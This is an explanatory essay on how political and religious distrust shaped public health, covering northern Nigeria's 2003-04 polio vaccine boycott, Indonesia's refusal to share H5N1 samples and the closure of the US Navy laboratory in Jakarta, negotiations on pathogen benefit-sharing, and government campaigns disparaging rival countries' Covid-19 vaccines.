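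Some of the doubts had a factual basis. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which in rare cases causes paralysis, and many polio-free countries had switched to an injected vaccine for this reason. The emir of Dutse asked why Nigerian children should take drops that were not good enough for American children. His question was fair and had nothing to do with HIV or sterility. But the injected vaccine cost more and was harder to deliver, and where wild polio still circulates, the drops prevent far more paralysis than they cause.

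### Global politics and local politics

Researchers weigh these causes differently. Ghinai and colleagues argue that earlier work concentrated on the international response and neglected Kano itself. They think the boycott began and lasted because of local conditions and a few influential men, among them Ahmed and Shekarau. John Campbell, then the American ambassador, made a similar argument to Kaufmann and Feldbaum, telling them that the real issue was the north's disaffection with President Olusegun Obasanjo. Obasanjo, a born-again Christian from the south, had just beaten a northern Muslim, Muhammadu Buhari, and his government had called the north's adoption of Islamic law unconstitutional. Southerners also controlled the well-paid jobs in the polio programme.

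Yahya gives more weight to resentment of American foreign policy, but also cites the collapse of primary health care. She objects to officials' use of the word "rumours" because she thinks it lets them dismiss anxieties that had a logic to them. Jegede lists political, religious and historical causes without ranking them.

The wars alone do not seem to explain the boycott. Muslims everywhere watched the same wars, yet all but five of the 57 members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC), an association of states with large Muslim populations, were already free of polio. Most of northern Nigeria's states also kept vaccinating. Kano, unlike them, had a new opposition governor who owed his election partly to Buhari and partly to Ahmed's council.

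Local politics explains much less about why households refused the vaccine. Many families turned vaccinators away even in Muslim states without a ban. In Bauchi an immunisation official told Yahya that districts with large Christian populations accepted the drops more readily than mainly Muslim ones, though clinics were presumably about as poor in both. A story about a war on Muslims would explain that difference in a way that a quarrel between a governor and a president would not.

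Kenya is a rough comparison. Its Catholic bishops called for a boycott of the polio vaccine in 2015, also alleging that it was contaminated with oestrogen, a female sex hormone, but the boycott failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* attributes the different outcome to northern Nigeria's history, including the four-child policy, Trovan and a long-standing reluctance to use modern health services. In 2003, 8% of people in the north used such services, compared with 64% in the south. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The wars probably explain why the story involved America, and Kano's politics probably explain why it led to a ban.

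### What the boycott cost

Nigeria's wild polio cases rose steeply. The 2002 and 2003 figures come from the CDC, the half-year count from the US Embassy in Abuja, the 2006 figure from Ghinai and colleagues, and the last figure from The Communication Initiative.

| Period | Wild polio cases in Nigeria |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 202 |
| 2003 | 355 |
| 1 January to 23 June 2004 | 259 |
| 2006 | 1,143 |
| 2012 | 122 |

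In the first half of 2004 Nigeria accounted for 77% of the world's polio cases. By March of that year the virus had reached eight countries that had been free of polio and caused 63 cases there, according to the CDC. Kaufmann and Feldbaum report that it eventually reached twenty countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that controlling the outbreak cost more than $500 million. In 2005, probably carried by pilgrims or migrant workers, the virus reached Yemen, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, which had supplied the vaccine that ended the boycott. Jegede reports that this spread paralysed more than 1,500 children.

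The ban was only partly responsible for this. Nigeria's cases had been climbing since 2000, when there were fewer than 50, and Kano's two outbreaks of 2003 began in March and May, before the suspension. Vaccination campaigns were also poor in places that never boycotted them. In twelve of the thirteen states where the virus was endemic, fewer than 60% of children with paralysis not caused by polio, the group the CDC used to estimate coverage, had received three or more doses. The peak of 1,143 cases came two years after Kano had resumed vaccination. The boycott let an existing epidemic grow and spread abroad, but no study cited here separates its effect from that of weak campaigns.

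Suspicion also spread to other vaccines. Shekarau said he had banned the polio drops partly to stop people from refusing other vaccinations. But in April 2004, the US Embassy in Abuja reported that many areas of Kano were rejecting a meningitis vaccine during an outbreak of the disease.

### Rival tests

The federal government first tried to settle the dispute by having the vaccine tested. On 29 October 2003 it set up the technical committee whose favourable report Ahmed's council rejected. Ahmed had complained from the start that the testers were "interested parties like UNICEF", which supplied the vaccine. The government then appointed another committee, which included members from the main Muslim umbrella organisation. The council rejected that committee too, because it wanted to choose the members itself.

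Kano meanwhile used its own scientists. Haruna Kaita, a dean of pharmacy at a northern university, led tests in India and reported traces of oestrogen. He called the vaccine "unwholesome, substandard and fake". The polio initiative blamed slightly impure water in the tests, and said that even the amount he reported would have no effect on health. Kaita found this explanation absurd, and years later told Ghinai and colleagues that the authorities had "mismanaged a simple issue" by fighting a media war instead of engaging with northern scientists.

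The dispute over traces of contamination did the government more harm than the traces themselves. Federal officials first assured the public that the vaccine was clean, and later called the contamination insignificant. On 30 March 2004, Shekarau told American diplomats that his own scientists could now explain to people that the amounts were harmless. He warned them against continuing to deny the contamination, saying "if you insist it is not there, nobody will believe you" (US Embassy in Abuja, *Kano State Governor on Polio, Elections*, 2004). Whether the traces were real or came from the test, the flat denial had made the government look willing to clear any vaccine.

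In February 2004 the government sent 25 people, including scientists, religious and traditional leaders, northern state officials and journalists, to watch tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia. The representative of the Sultan of Sokoto, Nigeria's most senior Muslim leader, said on his return that he would have his own children vaccinated. The government then withheld the results without explanation, which fed more suspicion. When it published them in March, the Sultan accepted that the vaccine was safe. Zamfara hosted the launch of the next vaccination round on 22 March, with President Obasanjo and the Sultan present, and every northern state except Kano took part.

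### Muslim governments and scholars

The polio initiative had been trying to win Muslim support abroad since 2003. Its staff approached the OIC because the OIC's polio-free members could answer questions about the vaccine from their own experience, and because the organisation's support would counter the idea that Western donors ran the programme. An OIC summit in Malaysia that October urged member states, including Nigeria, to speed up eradication. Senior clerics and scholars in Egypt and Saudi Arabia issued fatwas in favour of vaccination, as did the Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of Muslim jurists. In March 2004 the prominent scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi said he was astonished at his colleagues in Kano, and that the same vaccine had worked in more than fifty Muslim countries.

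The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, also sent an envoy, Ibrahim Gambari. The UN does not normally send officials to negotiate in their own country, but Gambari was a Nigerian whose father was a northern Muslim emir and whose mother came from the south. He spent four hours arguing with Ahmed and asked both him and Shekarau to consider that they might be wrong. Neither gave way, though Gambari thought he had raised some doubts. The idea of buying vaccine from a Muslim country, to be chosen by northern health officials, first came up during his visit.

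None of this changed Kano's position at once. When eight northern governors met Shekarau on 19 March, he still insisted on buying his own vaccine, according to the US Embassy in Abuja. But an official of the polio initiative told Kaufmann and Feldbaum that the fatwas let politicians move the dispute out of religion and into politics, where they could reach a deal.

### The Indonesian vaccine

Under a deal that Kano's deputy governor described in late April, a state delegation would go to Indonesia with federal officials, and Kano would allow the drops again if the delegation was satisfied. Shekarau had told the Americans that Kano's part in the purchase was what mattered. After a first dose from somewhere safe, he said, people would not care if the next one came from France. *Nigerian state to lift ban on polio vaccine* (Mail & Guardian, 2004) reported that officials in Kano announced in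 May that they had a "safe" batch.

Kano's delegates soon discovered that the Indonesian company, which Yahya and Jegede call Biopharma, was already a licensed supplier to the global programme. UNICEF quietly diverted shipments from the company to Nigeria. Kano was therefore getting a vaccine that Nigerian children had taken before the boycott, and the only real change was that Kano's own people had chosen it.

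The plan nearly failed when Lawan Bichi, the pharmacist who had been acting as Kano's scientist, tested the Indonesian vaccine and reported unacceptable levels of two female hormones, oestradiol and progesterone. Kano asked the WHO to pay for more international tests, but it refused, saying there had been enough. Shekarau sidelined Bichi and appointed eight men to review his report. American officials heard that at least five of them favoured vaccination.

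After the eight-man review ended in his favour, Shekarau put drops of the polio vaccine into his infant daughter's mouth on 31 July 2004 in the farming village of Takai. He told the guests that a committee "from our own people" had confirmed that the vaccine was safe, according to Al Jazeera's *Nigerians restart polio immunisation*.

### What changed the governor's mind

Shekarau may have privately supported vaccination while he defended the ban in public as the lesser evil. On 3 November 2003 he took an American diplomat aside and said that he supported vaccination but could not impose it on frightened parents. The US Embassy in Abuja's *Kano State Governor Strategy to Implement Polio Vaccination Program* (2003) records that he had appointed a committee of experts and others likely to be sympathetic, and already had a good idea of what it would conclude. He was wrong, because Kano's scientists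 later reported traces of hormone in the vaccine. He may also have told the Americans what they wanted to hear.

On this reading, laboratory results could not have settled the matter in Kano, because Governor Shekarau never doubted the vaccine. His treatment of Bichi, the tester Kano trusted, supports this, since he replaced Bichi after Bichi condemned a vaccine that Kano also trusted. The US Embassy in Abuja reported in June that Shekarau's government wanted a "soft-landing" and that he was meeting dissenters to win them over before announcing anything. David Heymann, who led the WHO's polio work, suggested a panel of paediatricians that could recommend a restart, which would give Shekarau similar cover.

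Outside pressure may have hurried Shekarau. The WHO was drafting advice that travellers from the region should be vaccinated, and its officials made sure he knew that this could apply to Kano's pilgrims to Mecca. A Saudi requirement that pilgrims take the vaccine would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that it was part of a Western plot. But Kano had agreed to buy vaccine from Indonesia by April, and the WHO did not announce its consultation on travel measures until 30 June, in the same statement that reported Kano's intention to resume vaccination. American diplomats also worried that threatening a travel ban would harden opinion in the north.

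The boycott may have ended for other reasons. Many of the people Kaufmann and Feldbaum interviewed suspected a private bargain between Nigerian politicians, though others thought a bargain would have leaked. The boycott may also have stopped being politically useful. Shekarau's party won 32 of the 37 declared results in Kano's local elections on 27 March, three days before he explained his terms to the Americans. But he had already been demanding his own vaccine supply before the vote, so the timing is weak evidence for this explanation.

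Kaufmann and Feldbaum decline to credit any single step with ending the boycott. That is reasonable for the crisis as a whole, but the order of events allows a more definite answer for each place. In Zamfara, and in the districts that had not taken part in the February round, vaccination resumed immediately after the observed tests and the Sultan's endorsement, and the CDC credits the test report. In Kano the same evidence failed. Control over the purchase worked there because it let Shekarau reverse himself without admitting that the federal government had been right. The new supplier and the last committee helped him do this, though neither provided new information about the vaccine.

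### Parents after the ban

Many parents remained unwilling to vaccinate their children after the leaders' agreement. After the launch in Zamfara, a newspaper from Sokoto reported that only 3 of 70 parents questioned there said they would do so. In Kano, the first round reached 58% of children, according to the US broadcaster VOA. The Mail & Guardian reported that one vaccinator went to an Islamic school the day after the governor's speech expecting a welcome, but the teacher waved him away and the children ran.

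Coverage then improved. WHO's *Kano State, Nigeria fully endorses OPV* (2004) reports the governor's figures of 2.1 million children vaccinated in the July round and 2.5 million in September. Yahya's interviews in mid-2005 give reason for caution about these figures. A woman who had worked as a vaccinator in Kano told Yahya that most households still refused. Another mother said her husband would not let the teams touch their son but had allowed the same vaccine at the local clinic, where she had known the nurse for years. For this family, the nurse mattered more than the country of manufacture or the laboratory reports, and the door-to-door campaign could not send someone they knew as well.

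Violence later made vaccination harder. In February 2013 militants of Boko Haram, an Islamist group hostile to Western education, killed ten vaccinators in the city of Kano. The authorities then confined polio vaccination there to clinics and hospitals. Nigeria had recorded more than half of the world's polio cases in 2012.

Nigeria nevertheless stopped wild polio within a few years. Taylor and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding vaccine hesitancy in polio eradication in northern Nigeria* that the country went 24 months without a case before the virus reappeared in the north in mid-2016. No more wild cases appeared after that outbreak, and in August 2020 an independent commission certified the WHO's African region, including Nigeria, as free of wild polio.

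Nigeria still has polio outbreaks that originate from the oral vaccine. Where too few children are immune, the weakened virus in the vaccine can pass from child to child and, over time, regain its power to paralyse. These strains paralysed several hundred Nigerian children in 2021. The remedy is to vaccinate more children, so vaccination teams must ask parents to accept drops against a disease that earlier drops helped to cause. This makes the case for vaccination harder to make than it was in 2003, when the accusation against the vaccine was false.

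## Indonesia: refusing to share bird flu samples

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratories. The virus had killed more people there than in any other country, and a foreign company was planning a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesian officials feared that Indonesians would never get the vaccine. The government also closed a US Navy laboratory in Jakarta that politicians suspected of spying. The WHO's member states settled the sample dispute in 2011 with contracts that require flu vaccine companies to give something in return, and they are now arguing over similar terms for other diseases.

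### How the flu network worked

For about fifty years, countries had sent flu viruses abroad out of goodwill, without payment. A national laboratory isolated the virus from a patient, and samples went to a regional laboratory and to one of four WHO centres, in Tokyo, Melbourne, London and Atlanta, according to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007). Scientists there read the virus's genes to see how it was changing and whether it was becoming resistant to drugs. The WHO used the results to judge pandemic risk, and companies used the strains to make vaccines.

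Every country benefited from the warnings, but few could expect to get the vaccines. Most manufacturers were in rich countries, which were also their main customers. *Donor Leverage and Access to Bird Flu Vaccines* quotes an estimate from the *Lancet*, a medical journal, that protecting everyone would take 6.2 billion doses of pandemic vaccine. The world's factories could make 500 million, about 8% of that. At a WHO board meeting in January 2007, Suwit Wibulpolprasert of Thailand complained that poor countries were sending their viruses to rich ones, and that in a pandemic "they survive and we die".

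### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

Indonesia found its first human cases in July 2005 and sent specimens to two laboratories in the network, the CDC and Hong Kong University. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and colleagues, 2008) gives Indonesian officials' account of what went wrong. They wrote that from April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without asking or even telling Indonesia, and that others offered Indonesians co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished.

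The officials argued that this broke WHO guidance of March 2005. They quoted it as requiring laboratories to get the supplying country's permission before publishing results or passing viruses outside the network. The guidance was no longer online, and the WHO declined to comment on their article, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008). The evidence for a breach therefore comes largely from the officials' own quotations.

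In late 2006 a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company, CSL, planned to make a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. CSL rejected any claim of ownership, saying that viruses have no territorial origin and constantly mutate (Oneindia, 2007). *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that the WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of viruses from its network without the supplying countries' consent. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, then stopped sharing samples.

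Indonesia's main complaint was therefore well founded. Its officials objected that nobody had asked them and that nothing guaranteed Indonesians a share of the vaccines. They can't have objected to vaccine-making itself, because in 2006 they had chosen to keep sending samples to the CDC, partly so that it could prepare viruses for vaccines.

Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. An adviser to Supari replied that it wanted affordable vaccines for developing countries, perhaps through a trust that would buy in bulk or charge poorer countries less, according to the Taipei Times (2008). But in February 2007 Indonesia had made an agreement with the American company Baxter, and the WHO understood beforehand that this would give Baxter rights to Indonesian viruses. Baxter said others could still have the viruses.

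Hameiri (2014), in *Avian influenza, 'viral sovereignty', and the politics of health security in Indonesia*, argues that Supari used the language of sovereignty in a domestic political struggle. This wouldn't undermine the complaint about vaccines, since delegates from Thailand and Bahrain, who had no stake in Indonesian politics, made it too.

Her other suspicions went well beyond the evidence. In a book that sold widely in Indonesia, she warned that other countries could turn shared viruses into biological weapons. She also recalled telling an American envoy that some people in rich countries might be "insane enough to reengineer the viruses" and start an outbreak in the Third World. *History of scrub typhus in Indonesia* reports that Indonesian virus material had gone without permission to a database at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which also designs American nuclear weapons. This probably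 made her fears easier to believe, but it does not show that anyone at the laboratory was working on a bird flu weapon.

### The US Navy's laboratory in Jakarta

The US Navy had run a medical laboratory, Naval Medical Research Unit No. 2 (NAMRU-2), in Jakarta since 1970. Its original mission there was to study infectious diseases of military importance, according to the National Academies' *Naval Medical Research Unit 2 Indonesia Avian and Pandemic Influenza Activities*. The laboratory detected Indonesia's first human case of H5N1. By 2008 it had about 175 staff, 19 of them American.

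Suspicion of the laboratory predated the flu dispute. In 1999 the armed forces chief and the foreign minister asked the president to stop the laboratory's work, saying that it compromised national security and offered little benefit. The laboratory's agreement expired in 2005. In talks on a new one, the United States wanted diplomatic status for all 19 Americans, but Indonesia would grant immunity to only two. Khalik (2008) reported in *Suspicions mount against U.S. laboratory* that a professor of international law asked why researchers needed protection from prosecution. The defence minister said that the Americans had refused to let Indonesian military scientists take part.

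The public evidence that the laboratory was spying was circumstantial. Accusers pointed to its secrecy, immunity and ownership by the Navy, and lawmakers proposed a task force to investigate, as The Jakarta Post (2008) reported. The US embassy denied that the laboratory gathered intelligence and said that most of its staff were Indonesians working with local health officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flu virus lab is threatened*. Outsiders could not easily check the denial; many government offices complained that the laboratory was hard to get into. Even Indonesians who did not believe the laboratory was spying could doubt that the Navy put their interests first.

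Indonesia suspended the laboratory's work in 2008. Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, lead author of the officials' article, became health minister in October 2009 and kept it shut. "We had to close Namru-2 because it was a military unit," she said, according to The Jakarta Post's *New health minister to keep Namru-2 closed* (2009).

The two governments tried to replace the Navy laboratory with a civilian research centre. A leaked cable, the US Embassy Jakarta's *Health Cooperation-No Agreement to Launch* (2010), records how the talks failed that February. The Americans accepted civilian leadership and joint decisions on research, but insisted that Navy staff remain because no other agency had the people or money. They discussed giving Indonesia "political cover" to accept the Navy staff, much as a change of vaccine supplier had given Kano's governor cover to lift his ban. Indonesia's negotiators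 wanted no American military personnel, and an Indonesian director with control over American resources. They also wanted to exclude disease surveillance from the centre's work, because some legislators would see it as a violation of sovereignty. Indonesia set 15 March 2010 as the deadline for closing the laboratory permanently.

*The End of the United States Naval Medical Research Unit-2 Project* (Oktaviani and Sudirman, 2024) concludes that the laboratory did its medical work well but never won Indonesians' trust, and that Indonesia still depended on others for health security after the laboratory left. Oktaviani and Sudirman interviewed only two people, one of them Supari, so their study is weak evidence of what Indonesians in general thought.

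### Viral sovereignty and the reply to it

"Viral sovereignty" is the idea that a state has sovereign rights over the viruses found in its territory and may decide who gets them. The legal argument for it was strong. A state controls what is on its territory unless it has agreed otherwise, and the flu network was not based on a treaty. The WHO's revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, require states to share "public health information" and list examples such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths, but not samples. An earlier draft had mentioned samples separately from information, in a clause on deliberate releases, but the negotiators dropped it. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, also requires a state's consent before others use its genetic resources.

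Indonesia also had a practical argument for withholding its samples, since experts already knew that poor countries would get little pandemic vaccine and goodwill had not solved the problem. Less than five months after Indonesia withheld them, the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, asked the WHO to set up a vaccine stockpile and draft fair terms for sharing viruses. Fidler, an American lawyer who rejected much of Indonesia's legal case, accepted that withholding the samples had given it useful leverage.

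The case against withholding samples starts with how dangerous the virus was. It killed 81% of people with confirmed infections in Indonesia, though it did not yet spread easily between people. If that changed, scientists would need fresh samples from the worst-hit country to notice in time, and Indonesians would probably be among the first to die. Other poor countries, which had no more say over vaccine prices than Indonesia, would also be exposed. Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous".

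Fidler also doubted that the biodiversity treaty applied to bird flu viruses. The treaty protects plants, animals and other resources that countries want to conserve, but bird flu had invaded Indonesia and the government was trying to get rid of it. The United States argued that the health regulations oblige every country to share viruses "without preconditions". Supporters of this view said that rules meant to detect pandemics make little sense if a state may withhold the virus.

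Fidler points out that a country could have a duty to share samples for surveillance and still bargain over their use in vaccines. Indonesia was withholding them for both purposes. But a country loses much of its leverage once the network has its virus, so this works only if the laboratories withhold samples from companies until the terms are settled. The 2005 guidance had included a similar promise, and Indonesia believed that the network had broken it.

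In September 2007 Indonesia shared samples from two fatal cases in Bali, and the next March Supari promised to resume sharing with WHO researchers after receiving assurances about consent. But by mid-2008 Indonesia had confirmed 52 more human cases and given foreign researchers samples from only six, according to a Western scientist who spoke anonymously to the *Los Angeles Times*. The feared pandemic did not come, though nobody could have known that at the time.

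### The 2011 framework

In October 2009 Sedyaningsih was still refusing to resume sharing until a global mechanism existed, according to the Taipei Times (2009). The World Health Assembly adopted one in 2011, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It puts sharing viruses and sharing benefits "on an equal footing", and makes benefit sharing an obligation through two standard contracts. One covers transfers between laboratories in the network, and the other binds the WHO and any outside body that receives a virus, such as a vaccine company.

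In return for the virus, a vaccine maker typically promises either to give the WHO at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or to reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* describes other options, including antiviral drugs and royalty-free licences for developing countries. The WHO would distribute the products. A tenth of the production capacity the *Lancet* described in 2007 would have been 50 million doses, less than 1% of what the world needed.

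Companies also pay the WHO an annual contribution based on their sales of seasonal flu vaccine. Most manufacturers pay although it is voluntary, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, but some in the industry feel that the WHO gives too little attention to their views on how to spend the money. The WHO's partners had contributed $198 million by 2020, according to *COVID-19*, a review of the WHO's role in pandemics.

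The vaccine promises take effect only in a flu pandemic, and the last one, in 2009, came before the framework. According to a 2019 article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, described in *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*, the framework would probably secure the viruses in a pandemic but was highly unlikely to secure the promised benefits. If so, it would repeat the imbalance Indonesia complained about.

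The framework also has a loophole, because the materials that trigger the contract don't include genetic sequence data, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains. A company that can work from a published sequence may never need the physical sample. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* describes this problem and adds that the WHO has had less bargaining power than the framework's negotiators expected.

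### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

The World Health Assembly adopted a wider pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025 but left its hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, for later. In May 2026 it gave negotiators another year. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the African group and the European Union have each proposed a system with a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. They disagree about where samples and data should be kept, who may pass them on, and when a company's obligations begin. More than 80 states, mostly developing ones, want complete standard contracts in the annex itself. The alternative is to set minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer.

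*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September 2026 round ended without consensus, though delegates saw their positions converging. Negotiators have not decided whether to exclude influenza viruses, which the 2011 framework already covers. After another round in November, the member states reaffirmed that they intend to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

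Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, objects to the basic bargain of trading access to pathogens for a share of the benefits. Love argues that restricting access would slow research, and that companies can often get a pathogen from another source. Proving which sample or sequence they used may also be impossible. The Zika outbreak supports the point about other sources. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that Brazilian law held up access to samples in 2016, but the virus soon reached Puerto Rico, where the CDC could easily collect it.

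Love proposes that governments impose the obligation when they authorise a vaccine for sale. This would be easier to enforce, since a company can't hide what it sells. But the governments with the most power over manufacturers are those with the largest markets, and in a pandemic they would buy vaccines for their own people first.

### American deals for specimens

The United States has meanwhile signed its own health aid agreements with around two dozen African countries since 2025, and at least nine of them have promised to send specimens and data within five days of a request, according to Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*.

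| | 2011 framework | US specimen agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Flu viruses with pandemic potential | Specimens and health data on request |
| Recipients | The WHO's network, then companies under contract to the WHO | The US government, then up to ten unnamed American organisations |
| Return | Vaccines, drugs or licences for the WHO to distribute | Resulting treatments, if funds allow and after American needs, at the country's own expense |

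In 2007 American delegates had insisted that countries share viruses without preconditions, and now the United States was attaching specimen clauses to health aid. The clauses could also weaken the WHO's future system, because an American company that gets a pathogen this way might not need to sign a WHO contract. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked the secrecy of the deals. The agreements do state a health purpose, tracking diseases that could become epidemics.

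Zimbabwe rejected its deal in February 2026, partly because of these clauses. Its spokesman said the country would provide "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance of getting the products. In September the United States ended all health assistance to Zimbabwe. It also announced it would phase out HIV funding for Namibia, which had reportedly rejected some of the clauses, though neither government publicly linked the funding cut to the rejection. Zambia negotiated for longer, and in October its health minister announced a revised five-year agreement with $1.5 billion from the United States and no obligation to share specimens.

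## Covid-19: governments disparaging rival countries' vaccines

Before the pandemic, militants, clerics and local politicians in Pakistan and Nigeria had told parents that a foreign vaccine was a plot. During the pandemic, governments spread similar suspicion about each other's vaccines. From the spring of 2020 to mid-2021, the US military used fake social media accounts to turn people in the Philippines, Central Asia and the Middle East against Chinese vaccines. Russian and Chinese state media attacked Western vaccines over much of the same period. Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine as a result.

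### The US military's campaign against Sinovac

Reuters exposed the American campaign on 14 June 2024, and Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) carries the investigation in full. Reuters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, military contractors and researchers. It found at least 300 accounts on X, then called Twitter, that posed as Filipinos and matched former military officials' descriptions of the operation. Almost all of them dated from the summer of 2020 and centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". One post that July said that the virus and the vaccine both came from China, so readers should not trust China. Another called Chinese face masks and vaccines fake. The military's fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in all. When Reuters asked X about the 300 accounts, the company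 concluded that they belonged to a coordinated bot campaign and removed them.

US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own campaign against Chinese vaccines, aimed at Muslims. Its posts claimed that the vaccines contained pork gelatin, which might make them forbidden under Islamic law. One meme showed a pig made of syringes. X used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to the command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. Sinovac, the Chinese company whose vaccine the Philippines was waiting for, has said that it uses no pig materials. Many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take a vaccine even if it contained pork gelatin, because it saved lives. Allies of the Pakistani Taliban had made a very similar claim to parents about pig fat.

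The officers behind the campaign worried about China's influence, not about the safety of its vaccine. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan. China was also promising vaccines to poor countries while the US vaccine programme served Americans first. In July 2020 the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, said he had asked China's leader for early access to its vaccine. In the same speech he promised to stop challenging China in the South China Sea. A senior American officer told Reuters that the United States had shared its own vaccines badly, "so what was left to us was to throw shade on China's".

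### Who approved the campaign and who stopped it

General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed Washington for the campaign. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. Their opposition might have stopped the plan in earlier years, but in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when running psychological operations against China and Russia. *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*, an opinion article in Scientific American, claims that Esper approved the campaign itself, but Reuters reported only that his order had cleared the way for it.

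The American government had reason to know the risks. In 1987 the CIA warned that Soviet disinformation blaming the United States for AIDS could damage American influence in Africa, according to an analysis in Think Global Health. The promise the CIA made after its sham vaccination drive in Abbottabad did not cover military propaganda.

Facebook's staff spotted the fake accounts easily and warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda but carried on. Soon after Joe Biden became president in January 2021, Facebook took the matter to his National Security Council, which ordered the military that spring to stop all anti-vaccine messages. Reuters found that such posts continued in April.

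A later Pentagon audit criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. The Pentagon has since withdrawn parts of Esper's order, and commanders must again work closely with American diplomats. In February 2024, however, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services.

### The answer to Manila

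A senior US defence official admitted to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world, but gave no details. Eleven days after the story appeared, the Philippine foreign ministry told a Senate hearing it was still waiting for Washington to confirm or deny the report (Rocamora, 2024, *DFA waiting for US gov't to confirm or deny alleged anti-vax ops*).

In a document dated 25 June 2024, the day of the hearing, the Pentagon admitted that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy to Filipino audiences. It conceded "some missteps" and said it had stopped its messages about Covid vaccines and the virus's origins in August 2021. Neither government has published the document, but Duterte's former spokesman, Harry Roque, described it on a podcast. Reuters reviewed it and checked its contents with a source, as reported in The Star's *US admits to Philippines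 it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). In July 2024, however, a Pentagon spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the posts about the Philippines that Reuters had quoted, and would not say whether contractors had run those accounts.

Senator Imee Marcos, who led the hearing, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical" and asked whether the Philippines had any legal recourse. The official who had run the country's Covid vaccination programme doubted the story, as Cheng reported in *PH's ex-vaccine czar doubts alleged US-led 'anti-vax' campaign vs China*. China's embassy accused the US military of hypocrisy.

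### Russian and Chinese attacks on Western vaccines

Russia and China disparaged rival vaccines mostly in the open. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2021), tracked their messages from December 2020 to April 2021 and recorded more than 100 new pro-Kremlin disinformation claims about vaccination in 2021. State media in both countries promoted their own vaccines and misrepresented news reports to link deaths in Norway and Spain to the Pfizer vaccine. Russian outlets accused the European Medicines Agency, which assesses vaccines for the EU, of delaying Russia's Sputnik V for political reasons. They also accused Ukraine's government of genocide for refusing to buy it. Chinese outlets emphasized allergic reactions to Pfizer's vaccine and risks to the elderly. Russian outlets hardly mentioned Chinese vaccines, which suggests that each country was defending its own product rather than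 a shared position on vaccine safety.

The Kremlin and Beijing denied the EU's allegations, according to The Japan Times (2021). The EEAS is not neutral, since it works for the EU, one of the targets, but much of its evidence consists of broadcasts and official posts that anyone could look up. Reuters documented who ordered the American campaign, but nobody has done the same for these messages.

Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes a covert operation by Fazze, part of a marketing firm registered in Britain that worked mainly from Russia. Facebook removed 65 Facebook and 243 Instagram accounts linked to Fazze. In late 2020 the accounts told people in India and Latin America that the AstraZeneca vaccine would turn them into chimpanzees. In May 2021 they attacked Pfizer's vaccine, using an AstraZeneca document they said was hacked. Both waves came while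 governments were considering the vaccines for emergency use. Fazze also paid influencers to spread its claims without revealing the source, until several of them in Germany and France exposed the scheme. Facebook could not establish who had hired Fazze, so its findings do not show that the Russian state was behind the operation.

### The evidence of harm

Fazze's campaign had little effect, judging by the responses Facebook counted. People and bots made about 10,000 posts with its hashtags in one week of December 2020. The campaign's Instagram posts got about 1,000 likes in total, and most got none.

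The American campaign is much harder to assess. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after believing them. The briefing notes for the Philippine Senate's *Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2024) include the question of whether the propaganda led Filipinos to refuse Sinovac, or Covid vaccines altogether. No published study seems to have answered either question.

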